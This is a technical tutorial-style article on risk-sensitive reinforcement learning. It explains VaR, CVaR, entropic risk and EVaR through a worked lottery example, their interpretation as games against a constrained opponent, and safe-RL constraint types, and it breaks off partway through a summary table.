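# Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning as a Game, and What This Offers for Safety

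## Random returns, risk measures, safety objectives and games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It usually aims for a high average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, so that the agent accepts a somewhat lower average in exchange for fewer or milder bad outcomes. *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from surgery, where the shortest path to an organ may pass too close to an artery, and a planner that optimizes only average performance may still choose it.

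Many of these risk measures can also be described as games. A risk-averse agent behaves like a risk-neutral one facing an imagined opponent, who can change the probabilities to hurt it, but only within limits. One can then ask who moves first, whether the game has an equilibrium, and how much safety that equilibrium provides. Describing the measures both ways requires terms from finance and game theory.

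### Returns as random quantities

The agent's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each step, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Some policies also use what happened earlier in the episode, which matters more for cautious agents than for ordinary ones.

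The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$Z=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t .$$

Because the transitions are random, $Z$ is random too, so two runs of the same policy can end with different totals. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, picture each run as an entry in a histogram of returns. The ordinary objective, $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, uses only the mean of that histogram.

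Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the safe action returns 5 for certain. The risky action's average return is $0.9\times 10 + 0.1\times(-20) = 7$, so an agent that maximises only the average always chooses it, despite the 10% chance of losing 20.

Choosing the risky action for its higher average is reasonable if gains and losses add up across plays. Over a thousand plays, it earns about 7,000, while the safe action earns exactly 5,000. The choice is harder to justify if the −20 represents something that ends the series, such as a wrecked robot, because the chance of getting through twenty plays without a disaster is $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. The average also barely reflects how bad an outcome is if that outcome is rare enough. For example, a third action that gives a reward of 10 with probability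 0.999 and −2,000 with probability 0.001 has an average of 7.99, the highest of the three.

### Four risk measures

A risk measure is a rule that turns a random return into one number and gives bad outcomes more weight than the average does. Outcomes here are rewards, so higher is better, and a smaller risk level $\alpha$ means more caution. Conventions vary between sources and are worth checking first. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024) defines conditional value-at-risk on the upper tail, which suits costs. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) remarks that the field has not agreed on the sign of the parameter in entropic risk.

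Value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write it for rewards as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]=\sup\{z : \mathbb{P}[Z<z]\le\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$ the lottery has a VaR of 10, because the disaster has a probability of only 0.1 and so the 0.2-quantile is a good outcome. An agent that maximises VaR at this level therefore gambles, and would still gamble if the loss were 20 million instead of 20.

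Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the whole tail. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u[Z]\,du=\sup_{z}\Big(z-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-Z,0)\big]\Big).$$

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses the integral form with the opposite sign, and Hau and colleagues use the form with the supremum. For the lottery at $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the disaster, with probability 0.1, and another 0.1 of good outcomes, so the CVaR is $(0.1\times(-20)+0.1\times 10)/0.2=-5$. The safe action scores 5, so the agent now chooses it over the lottery. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ falls to zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

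The common shorthand for CVaR, the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR, is correct only for continuous returns. Godbout and colleagues include this restriction. Applied to the lottery, the shorthand would give 7, because every outcome is at or below 10.

Entropic risk works by bending the scale of rewards. Take an agent with the utility function $u(x)=(1-e^{-\beta x})/\beta$, which for positive $\beta$ rises ever more slowly with gains and falls ever more steeply with losses. Its certainty equivalent is the sure payment that it would accept in place of the gamble, and that payment is the entropic risk:

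$$\rho_\beta(Z)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big].$$

For small $\beta$, this is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. The lottery is worth about 6.6 at $\beta=0.01$ and about 4.0 at $\beta=0.05$. The agent switches to the safe action near $\beta=0.037$.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) returns to a risk level $\alpha$ and searches over all values of $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\sup_{\beta>0}\;-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big]\Big).$$

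EVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the lowest expected return over all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model is at most $-\log\alpha$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. At $\alpha=0.2$ the lottery's EVaR is about −15.9, far below its CVaR of −5. Because the same $\alpha$ can mean quite different degrees of caution under two measures, a comparison of algorithms "at $\alpha=0.2$" means little unless we know which measure each one uses.

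Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. In terms of rewards, a gamble that never pays less than another must not score lower; adding a sure amount to a gamble adds that amount to its score; doubling the stakes doubles the score; and two gambles held together score at least the sum of their separate scores. CVaR and EVaR have all four properties. Entropic risk violates the third, because doubling the stakes more than doubles the penalty for risk. VaR violates the fourth, and Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, complained that its use can discourage diversification. For example, at $\alpha=0.15$ one lottery has a VaR of 10. Splitting the stake equally between two independent lotteries makes the full loss ten times rarer, but the VaR drops to −5 because the chance of at least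 one bad draw is 0.19, which exceeds $\alpha$.

### Risk once per episode or at every step

In a problem with many steps the agent can apply a risk measure in two places. Static risk applies it once, to the return of the whole episode, as in $\rho\big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big)$. Nested risk applies it again at every step to the value of what follows, so that the value of a state under a fixed policy obeys

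$$V(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho\big(V(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the random next state. The vocabulary is unsettled. Mortensen and Talebi treat "nested", "iterated", "recursive" and "dynamic" as synonyms, and *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) likewise uses "dynamic" for the recursive kind. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) keeps "dynamic" for any sequence of risk evaluations over time, and "nested" for a sequence that starts from one-step measures and builds up recursively.

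Static and nested CVaR can differ a great deal. Suppose the agent plays the risky lottery twice, without discounting, at $\alpha=0.1$. The total is 20 with probability 0.81, −10 with probability 0.18 and −40 with probability 0.01. Static CVaR averages the worst tenth of these totals and gives −13. Nested CVaR first replaces the second round with the average of its worst tenth, −20, then does the same for the first round. The result is −40, the same value as if losing both rounds were certain, although this has probability 0.01.

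The choice between static and nested risk depends on the application, and Mortensen and Talebi treat them as separate modelling choices. Static risk is easier to interpret, but an agent that controls it may still enter dangerous states as long as the episode as a whole looks acceptable. Nested risk discourages such states at every step, but can be too cautious. It is also time-consistent, meaning that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps arrive. A static objective can lack this property, which gives the agent a reason to abandon its own plan partway through.

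### Chance in the world and doubt about the model

So far we have assumed that the probability of disaster is known to be 0.1. In practice, engineers have to estimate it. Suppose they watch twenty plays of the lottery and see two disasters. Their estimate is 0.1, but a true probability of 0.2 would not be surprising, and at 0.2 the risky action returns 4 on average, less than the safe action's 5. A risk-neutral agent that worries only that its model is wrong could therefore also choose the safe action.

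More evidence reduces only the doubt about probabilities. After a million plays, the engineers know the rate almost exactly, but the lottery is as risky as before. The usual model for this doubt is the robust MDP, in which the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set and plans for the worst member of it. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1995) solves one control problem with non-random disturbances as a game and another with random disturbances as risk-sensitive control, and connects the two in the limit of small noise.

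The two concerns can coincide mathematically, so they are easy to confuse. Some papers deliberately put both into one objective. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR in a model whose state includes the history from which the agent infers the true probabilities, so the tail contains both bad luck and bad models. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the two concerns distinct within a double-layered risk measure, and notes that few works in reinforcement learning have studied them jointly.

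### Four things "safe" can mean

A risk measure of the return treats harm as lost reward. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning instead counts harm separately, as a safety cost, and asks the agent to maximise average reward while it keeps that cost within a limit. The limits come in several forms, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers have rarely worked out how they relate. Four matter here:

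- Limit the average harm: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big]\le d$, where $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$.
- Limit the probability of harm: $\mathbb{P}[\text{the agent ever enters an unsafe state}]\le\delta$.
- Limit the average of the worst cases: the mean of the total cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is at most $d$. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give this form next to its counterpart for rewards, which maximises the mean return subject to a floor on CVaR.
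- Never enter a forbidden state: the probability of doing so is zero at every step.

The earlier actions separate these objectives. Let the size of the loss be the harm.

| | Lottery: loss of 20, probability 0.1 | Rare catastrophe: loss of 2,000, probability 0.001 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of episodes | 20 | 200 | 0 |
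| Forbidden outcome possible | yes | yes | no |

The lottery and the catastrophe have the same average harm. A limit on the probability of harm allows the catastrophe and rules out the lottery, while a limit on harm in the worst 1% of outcomes can do the reverse. Only the ban on forbidden outcomes rules out both at any setting, but it would also rule out almost every outdoor activity, because the chance of an accident is small but never zero.

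Some of the objectives imply others. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to $\delta$ also limits the probability to $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to design a constraint. Over an episode of $T+1$ steps, it assigns $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The $\delta/(T+1)$ terms sum to $\delta$, so this is the same as requiring at most $\delta$ expected unsafe steps. With discounting, the probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$.

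A low probability of harm does not guarantee a low expected count of unsafe steps. If a robot enters the unsafe zone in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for fifty steps, the probability of harm is 0.01 but the expected count is 0.5. Limiting the expected count therefore often restricts the agent more than the goal requires.

A limit on average harm can still allow much more harm in some episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has damage of exactly 5. If damage must only average 5 or less, the best policy that chooses from the current state alone goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. One episode in six then ends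 with no damage, and about one in six with ten units or more. *Saute RL* (2022) describes a limit that holds with probability one as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. Wachi and colleagues note that reward is usually lower under the stricter limit.

Safety constraints may also limit a total over time or apply at each step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use over a trip must stay below what the battery holds. A ban on forbidden states applies at each step. Constraints may also apply to the finished policy or to the agent while it is still learning. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for cumulative costs mostly aim to satisfy the constraint in the finished policy.

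### Games, and who moves first

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In the table, the agent picks a row and the opponent picks a column. Each entry is the agent's reward, which the opponent wants to be small.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 |

If the agent must choose first and the opponent sees the choice, the opponent answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The agent therefore chooses Bottom and gets 2, the maximin value (the largest of the row minima). If the opponent must choose first, the agent answers Left with Top and Right with Bottom. The opponent therefore chooses Right, and the agent gets 3, the minimax value. The difference between these two values, here 1, is the saddle-point gap. It measures what the second mover gains from seeing the other's choice.

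Randomising closes the gap. Let the agent play Top with probability 1/4. Left then pays it $\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac34\cdot 2=2.5$ on average, and Right pays $\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot 3=2.5$. If the opponent tosses a fair coin between the columns, both rows pay 2.5 as well. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the pair is a saddle point. In general, with $u$ for the agent's expected reward, $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ is a saddle point if

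$$u(\pi,\nu^*)\le u(\pi^*,\nu^*)\le u(\pi^*,\nu)$$

for every other strategy $\pi$ of the agent and $\nu$ of the opponent. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has one when players may randomise. At a saddle point the order of play no longer matters, provided that the second mover sees only the odds the first has chosen, and not how the dice fell.

A Nash equilibrium extends this idea to games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. It is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, the Nash equilibria are the saddle points. In a Stackelberg game, a leader first commits to a strategy, and a follower then sees it and responds as well as it can. If the agent leads and randomising is not allowed, the table is a Stackelberg game with value 2.

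When players move in sequence, a strategy has to cover situations that may never arise, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't require good play in those situations. Suppose the agent moves first, and the opponent plans to play Left after Bottom and to play Left one time in three after Top. The agent then averages 2 from either row, so it has no reason to leave Bottom. The opponent cannot do better against Bottom, so Bottom and this plan form a Nash equilibrium. But if the agent did play Top, the opponent would do better to always play Right, which would hold the agent to 1. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

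Games can also be played over the states of an MDP. In a Markov game, as Ghaemi and colleagues define it, all players act at the same time in each state, and their joint action sets the probabilities of the next state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses a turn-based version, in which only the agent acts in some states and only the adversary acts in others. This version suits an imagined adversary, which usually sees the agent's action before changing the probabilities.

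### Origins

These ideas developed in separate fields. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent with constant risk sensitivity that maximises the certainty equivalent of its reward, and gave procedures for problems with finite and infinite horizons. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved two control problems with exponential costs and found that the controllers matched those of a cooperative and a noncooperative game. In finance, worst cases entered through the theory of monetary risk measures, which Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit Artzner and colleagues with starting. Artzner and colleagues had argued in 1999 that methods based on sets of scenarios are a universal way to produce coherent risk measures. In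 2021 Godbout and colleagues set a learning agent against a learning adversary with a limited budget for changing the transition probabilities, and related the game's equilibrium to CVaR. They returned to the subject in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

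## How a risk measure becomes an opponent

The lottery from the previous section pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the safe action always pays 5. Suppose that an opponent watches the agent choose the lottery and may then replace the 0.1 with another probability $q$. The agent's expected reward becomes

$$10(1-q)-20q=10-30q,$$

so the opponent wants $q$ to be large. With no limit on the change, it sets $q=1$ and the lottery is worth −20. If it may not touch the odds at all, the lottery is worth its average, 7. CVaR, entropic risk and EVaR correspond to three different limits between these extremes. The safe action has only one outcome, so the opponent can do nothing to it. If changing the odds costs the opponent nothing, the agent should give up the lottery once the opponent can push $q$ above 1/6.

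### Worst cases over a set of distributions

Let $P$ be the distribution of returns in the agent's model, and let $Q$ be any other distribution over the same outcomes. A risk measure $\rho$ has the four properties that Artzner and colleagues proposed, and is therefore coherent, exactly when there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions for which

$$\rho(Z)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]\quad\text{for every gamble } Z.$$

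*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures* (Ni, 2025) gives the same theorem for costs, with a maximum instead of the minimum, and assumes the set is convex, closed and bounded.

Entropic risk is not coherent, but it belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which Föllmer and Weber trace to three independent proposals between 2000 and 2002. A convex measure keeps the first two properties, on dominance and on sure amounts, and replaces the other two with a weaker one: a gamble that splits the stake between two others must score at least the corresponding average of their scores. (The name comes from the version for losses, where the inequality runs the other way.) For these measures the opponent may choose any distribution but has to pay for it:

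$$\rho(Z)=\min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+D(Q)\big\}.$$

The agent receives the penalty $D(Q)$, so it has a plus sign. An infinite penalty rules out $Q$. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) also state this result as an if-and-only-if theorem for gambles with finitely many outcomes in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*. With infinitely many outcomes, the measure must also meet a continuity condition.

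The agent's own preferences determine the opponent's penalty $D(Q)$ for choosing $Q$. A gamble is acceptable if it scores at least zero. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, define $D(Q)$ as the largest expected loss, computed under $Q$, of any acceptable gamble. Subtracting a gamble $Z$'s score from each of its outcomes gives $Z-\rho(Z)$, which scores exactly zero and is therefore acceptable. Its expected loss under $Q$ is then at most $D(Q)$, which rearranges to $\rho(Z)\le\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+D(Q)$, so no choice of $Q$ can make the right-hand side lower than the agent's score. A separation argument shows that some $Q$ makes the two sides equal. The acceptable gambles form a convex set, a plane separates that set from any gamble outside it, and the coefficients of the plane are the opponent's probabilities.

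If the measure is coherent, an acceptable gamble stays acceptable at any stake. If such a gamble has a positive expected loss under $Q$, that loss grows without limit as the stake grows, so the penalty on each $Q$ is either zero or infinite. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ consists of the distributions with zero penalty.

### What the axioms mean for the game

Each axiom constrains the opponent. If one gamble never pays less than another, it must not score lower. This rule forces the opponent's weights to be non-negative, because if an outcome had a negative weight, improving it would lower the agent's score. The rule about sure amounts forces the weights to sum to one, which makes them probabilities and prevents the opponent from changing the value of a sure payment.

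Two gambles held together must score at least the sum of their separate scores, because the agent faces one opponent instead of two. When the agent evaluates the gambles separately, it scores each under its own worst distribution. When it holds both, the same distribution applies to both, so the combined result can be no worse.

If doubling the stakes must double the score, the opponent has to be able to change the odds without penalty. With a penalty, doubling the stakes would double the opponent's gain from changing the odds but leave the penalty the same, so the opponent would change them more and the score would more than double. Föllmer and Weber consider this doubling rule questionable for finance, since it makes a position that is acceptable at one size acceptable at every size. Penalizing the opponent according to how it changes the odds avoids that problem, and the entropic opponent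 is the standard example.

### CVaR and a cap on every outcome

The CVaR opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. For finitely many outcomes with model probabilities $p_i$, Hau and colleagues write the allowed set as all distributions $q$ with $\alpha q_i\le p_i$. To minimise the expected reward, the opponent raises the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then that of the next worst, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. All better outcomes get a probability of zero. This scales up the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the model's outcomes by $1/\alpha$, so the expected reward is the average over that fraction, which is the definition of CVaR.

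The supremum formula in the previous section comes out of the same game. For any number $z$ and any $Q$ within the caps,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]\;\ge\; z-\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max(z-Z,0)\big]\;\ge\; z-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(z-Z,0)\big].$$

The first step drops any surplus above $z$, and the second uses the cap. Both hold with equality when $z$ is the value-at-risk and $Q$ is the opponent's best choice, so maximising the right-hand side over $z$ gives the value of the game.

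In the lottery at $\alpha=0.2$, the cap on the loss is $0.1/0.2=0.5$. The opponent raises the chance of loss to 0.5, and the agent's expected reward is $10-15=-5$, which matches the CVaR computed earlier. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1 the cap is $0.1/\alpha$ and the score is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=10-\frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

This equals 5 at $\alpha=0.6$. The agent takes the lottery above that level and the safe action below it. Mild caution is enough to cause the switch, because the opponent only needs to be able to raise the chance of disaster from 0.1 to just over 0.167. At $\alpha=0.1$ the opponent can make the loss certain, so reducing $\alpha$ further changes nothing.

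### Entropic risk and a price on every change

The entropic opponent faces no caps. It may choose any distribution $Q$, provided that it pays the agent the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$, divided by $\beta$:

$$\rho_\beta(Z)=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big].$$

A larger $\beta$ makes changes cheaper and the agent more cautious. The second equality is known as the variational formula, and its proof is short. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{-\beta z}$, where $z$ is the reward in that outcome, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ into the KL divergence gives, for every $Q$,

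$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big]+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The opponent controls only the last term, which is never negative and is zero at $Q=Q^*$. The opponent's best move is therefore $Q^*$, which reweights every outcome in proportion to $e^{-\beta z}$. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

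For the lottery at $\beta=0.1$, the gain has weight $0.9\,e^{-1}\approx0.331$ and the loss has weight $0.1\,e^{2}\approx0.739$. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives a loss probability of about 0.69. The expected reward under these odds is about −10.72. The KL divergence is about 1.004, and dividing it by $\beta$ gives a penalty on the opponent of about 10.04. This is added to the agent's score, so the lottery scores about −0.68. The penalty offsets most of the harm the opponent does, so the tilted distribution alone would make the agent look far more pessimistic than it is.

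The opponent's penalty also shifts the point where the agent switches to the safe action. The entropic agent switches near $\beta=0.037$, where the opponent raises the chance of loss to about 0.25. This is well above the 1/6 at which the CVaR agent switches, because the entropic agent's opponent incurs a penalty of about 2.6 for raising the chance of loss.

If the rewards double to 20 and −40 while $\beta$ stays the same, the opponent has more to gain from changing the probabilities but faces the same penalty for doing so. It raises the chance of loss to about 0.98, and the score falls to about −17.2. With a coherent measure, doubling the rewards would only have doubled the score, from −0.68 to −1.36.

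### EVaR and a fixed budget

The EVaR opponent pays nothing, but the KL divergence of its distribution from the model may not exceed $-\log\alpha$. Föllmer and Knispel call the resulting measure the coherent entropic risk measure. Its link to entropic risk comes from putting a price on the budget. For any $\beta>0$ and any $Q$ within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\alpha\big)\;\ge\;\rho_\beta(Z)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\alpha,$$

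because the bracket is at most zero inside the budget. The best of these lower bounds over all $\beta$ is the formula for EVaR in the previous section. Föllmer and Knispel show that the opponent attains it. Its worst distribution is again an exponential tilt, with $\beta$ set by the budget instead of by the designer: the tilt grows until the KL divergence reaches $-\log\alpha$. If the budget is large enough to make the worst outcome certain, the opponent does that.

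At $\alpha=0.2$ the KL budget is about 1.61. The tilt that uses all of it has $\beta\approx0.135$ and raises the chance of loss to about 0.86, which gives the lottery a score of about −15.9. The CVaR opponent at the same level can raise the chance of loss only to 0.5, a change with a KL divergence of only about 0.51.

EVaR never gives a higher score than CVaR at the same $\alpha$. The CVaR opponent can increase any probability by at most a factor of $1/\alpha$. The logarithm of the factor it applies is therefore at most $-\log\alpha$ everywhere, and so is the average of that logarithm, which is the KL divergence. Since the EVaR opponent can choose any distribution whose KL divergence is at most $-\log\alpha$, it can choose every distribution the CVaR opponent can. The difference is large in the lottery, which the EVaR agent abandons at an $\alpha$ of about 0.98 and the CVaR agent only at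 0.6.

### Rare disasters and bundles of gambles

The limits differ most for rare outcomes. The third action in the previous section yields 10 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 with probability 0.001. At $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR opponent can raise the chance of catastrophe only to 0.005, for a score of about −0.05. The EVaR opponent raises it to about 0.32, for a score of about −641, because a limit on KL divergence allows a huge relative increase in a small probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the entropic opponent makes the catastrophe practically certain. It incurs a penalty of about 69, so the score is about −1,931.

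Ni favours EVaR partly because KL divergence is more common in machine learning than a cap on probability ratios as a measure of distance between distributions. That is a weak reason for choosing an opponent, given how much the choice affects which outcomes the agent guards against. Ni also reports the complaint that entropic risk is very sensitive to errors in the underlying distribution. In this example, the entropic score rises only from −1,931 to −1,908 if the true chance of catastrophe is ten times smaller, but it jumps to 10 if the model leaves the catastrophe out.

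A penalty on tilting and a budget for tilting also have different effects when independent lotteries are bundled. Suppose the agent must accept or reject a hundred lotteries together. The entropic opponent incurs a separate penalty for each lottery it tilts, so it tilts each one exactly as before, and the bundle scores −0.68 per lottery at $\beta=0.1$, whatever its size. The EVaR opponent must spread one budget over all hundred. At $\alpha=0.2$, it can raise each chance of loss only to about 0.158, and the bundle scores about 5.3 per lottery. The EVaR agent therefore rejects a single lottery but prefers a hundred of them to a hundred safe payments, while the entropic agent rejects both the single lottery and the bundle. Föllmer and Knispel prove more generally that, for $n$ independent copies, the amount EVaR deducts from the expected value per lottery shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$,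 while the entropic deduction per lottery does not shrink.

### Why value-at-risk has no such opponent

At $\alpha=0.2$ the VaR of the lottery is 10, more than its average of 7. An opponent that can always leave the odds alone would keep the value at or below the average, so no such opponent can produce VaR. This doesn't rule out an opponent with a more unusual set of allowed odds or penalties, but the diversification example in the previous section does.

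At $\alpha=0.15$ two independent lotteries $X$ and $Y$ each have a VaR of 10, while the half-and-half mixture has a VaR of −5. Suppose that an opponent with prices $D(Q)$ produced these numbers. Since each lottery alone scores 10, every $Q$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]+D(Q)\ge10\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_Q[Y]+D(Q)\ge10.$$

Averaging the two inequalities shows that the opponent cannot bring the mixture's value below 10 either, which contradicts the VaR of −5. An opponent restricted to a set of allowed distributions is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite, so the argument rules it out too.

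Föllmer and Knispel note that VaR behaves like a convex measure when all the returns are jointly Gaussian and $\alpha$ is at most 0.5. It stops doing so when returns are lumpy, such as when there is a small chance of a large loss, and those are the returns for which people usually want a risk measure. A designer who likes VaR but needs an opponent can use CVaR. CVaR is the least cautious convex measure that depends only on the distribution of returns and never scores a gamble above its VaR.

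### Risk-seeking agents and helpers

Giving $\beta$ a negative value turns the entropic agent into one that likes risk. With $\beta=-b$ and $b>0$, the same algebra yields

$$\tfrac{1}{b}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{bZ}\big]=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]-\tfrac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The second player now changes the odds in the agent's favour, and a penalty for the change is subtracted from the agent's score. At $b=0.1$ the second player lowers the chance of loss from 0.1 to about 0.006. The lottery then scores about 9.0, so the agent would turn down a sure payment of 8 to play it. CVaR also has a risk-seeking version, the average over the best fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, which equals the highest expected reward under the same caps. For this lottery, it is 10 at $\alpha=0.2$.

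It makes no difference who moves first with a helper, because both players maximise the same quantity. The order can matter with an opponent, and in a problem with several steps it can affect whether an algorithm finds the best policy.

### Whether anyone has to believe in the opponent

The opponent can be read as representing uncertainty about the world. The model may be wrong, and the set of distributions lists the ways it could be wrong. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, argue for CVaR on this ground: maximising it (they minimise costs) also protects the agent against modelling errors up to a given size. Föllmer and Weber similarly describe the distributions as plausible models that the agent takes more or less seriously, depending on their penalty, and compare them to stress tests. They also connect the mathematics to economic theories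 of preference. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed the classical axioms behind expected utility, and an agent that follows the relaxed axioms maximises its worst expected utility over a set of distributions. On this reading, the score is a lower bound on the average return if the true distribution is in the set. For example, the lottery returns at least −5 on average if the true chance of loss is at most 0.5.

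On this reading, the designer must fit the set to the evidence. Suppose again that engineers have seen two disasters in twenty plays. A true probability of 0.2 would not be surprising, and a CVaR opponent with $\alpha=0.5$ can raise the probability that far. With $\alpha=0.2$ the opponent can raise it to 0.5, but if that were the true probability, the chance of two or fewer disasters in twenty plays would be about one in five thousand. As a statement of doubt, $\alpha=0.2$ is much too pessimistic here. It is also too optimistic in one respect, because all three opponents can only reweight outcomes to which the model already gives some probability. A disaster missing from the model keeps probability zero, which limits the safety guarantees discussed later.

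The other reading treats the opponent as a computational tool. After a million plays the engineers know that the chance of loss is 0.1, but the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is still −5. The 0.5 only expresses how heavily the agent weighs its worst outcomes, and nobody believes it is the real chance of loss. Mazumdar and colleagues describe players who "imagine" adversaries, and then add those adversaries to the game as extra players because the larger game is easier to solve. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* treats a coherent measure as the largest expected loss across several distributions, and focuses on the size of that loss rather than on which distribution attains it.

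Entropic risk is both the certainty equivalent of an agent that fully trusts its model and has exponential utility, and the worst case for an agent that takes rewards at face value and distrusts its model. Föllmer and Weber separate these attitudes in principle, attributing ordinary risk aversion to the curve of the utility function and "model risk aversion" to the risk measure applied on top of it. But for entropic risk, the two descriptions give the same number for every gamble, so we could not tell them apart by observing any number of choices made with the same information.

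New information could distinguish an agent that doubts its model from one that simply dislikes bad outcomes. The first should shrink the opponent's set as data comes in, and after a million plays it should treat the lottery as worth about 7, while the second has no reason to change $\alpha$. Anyone who deploys a risk-averse agent therefore has to decide whether $\alpha$ represents doubt or dislike, or the agent will be cautious about the wrong thing as it learns.

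Ni suggests that a suitable risk measure can reduce both problems at once. It can, but the adjustments for the two problems multiply. Suppose that the true chance of loss could be as high as 0.2, and that the agent should also do well on average in the worst half of its outcomes. The first concern doubles the chance of loss from 0.1 to 0.2, and the second doubles it again to 0.4. Covering both requires $\alpha=0.25$, although either alone would require only $\alpha=0.5$.

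The table lists the limits on the opponent, with the average and the pure worst case as the two extremes.

| Measure | Opponent's limit | Worst distribution | Chance of loss in the lottery, and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No change | The model itself | 0.1; 7 |
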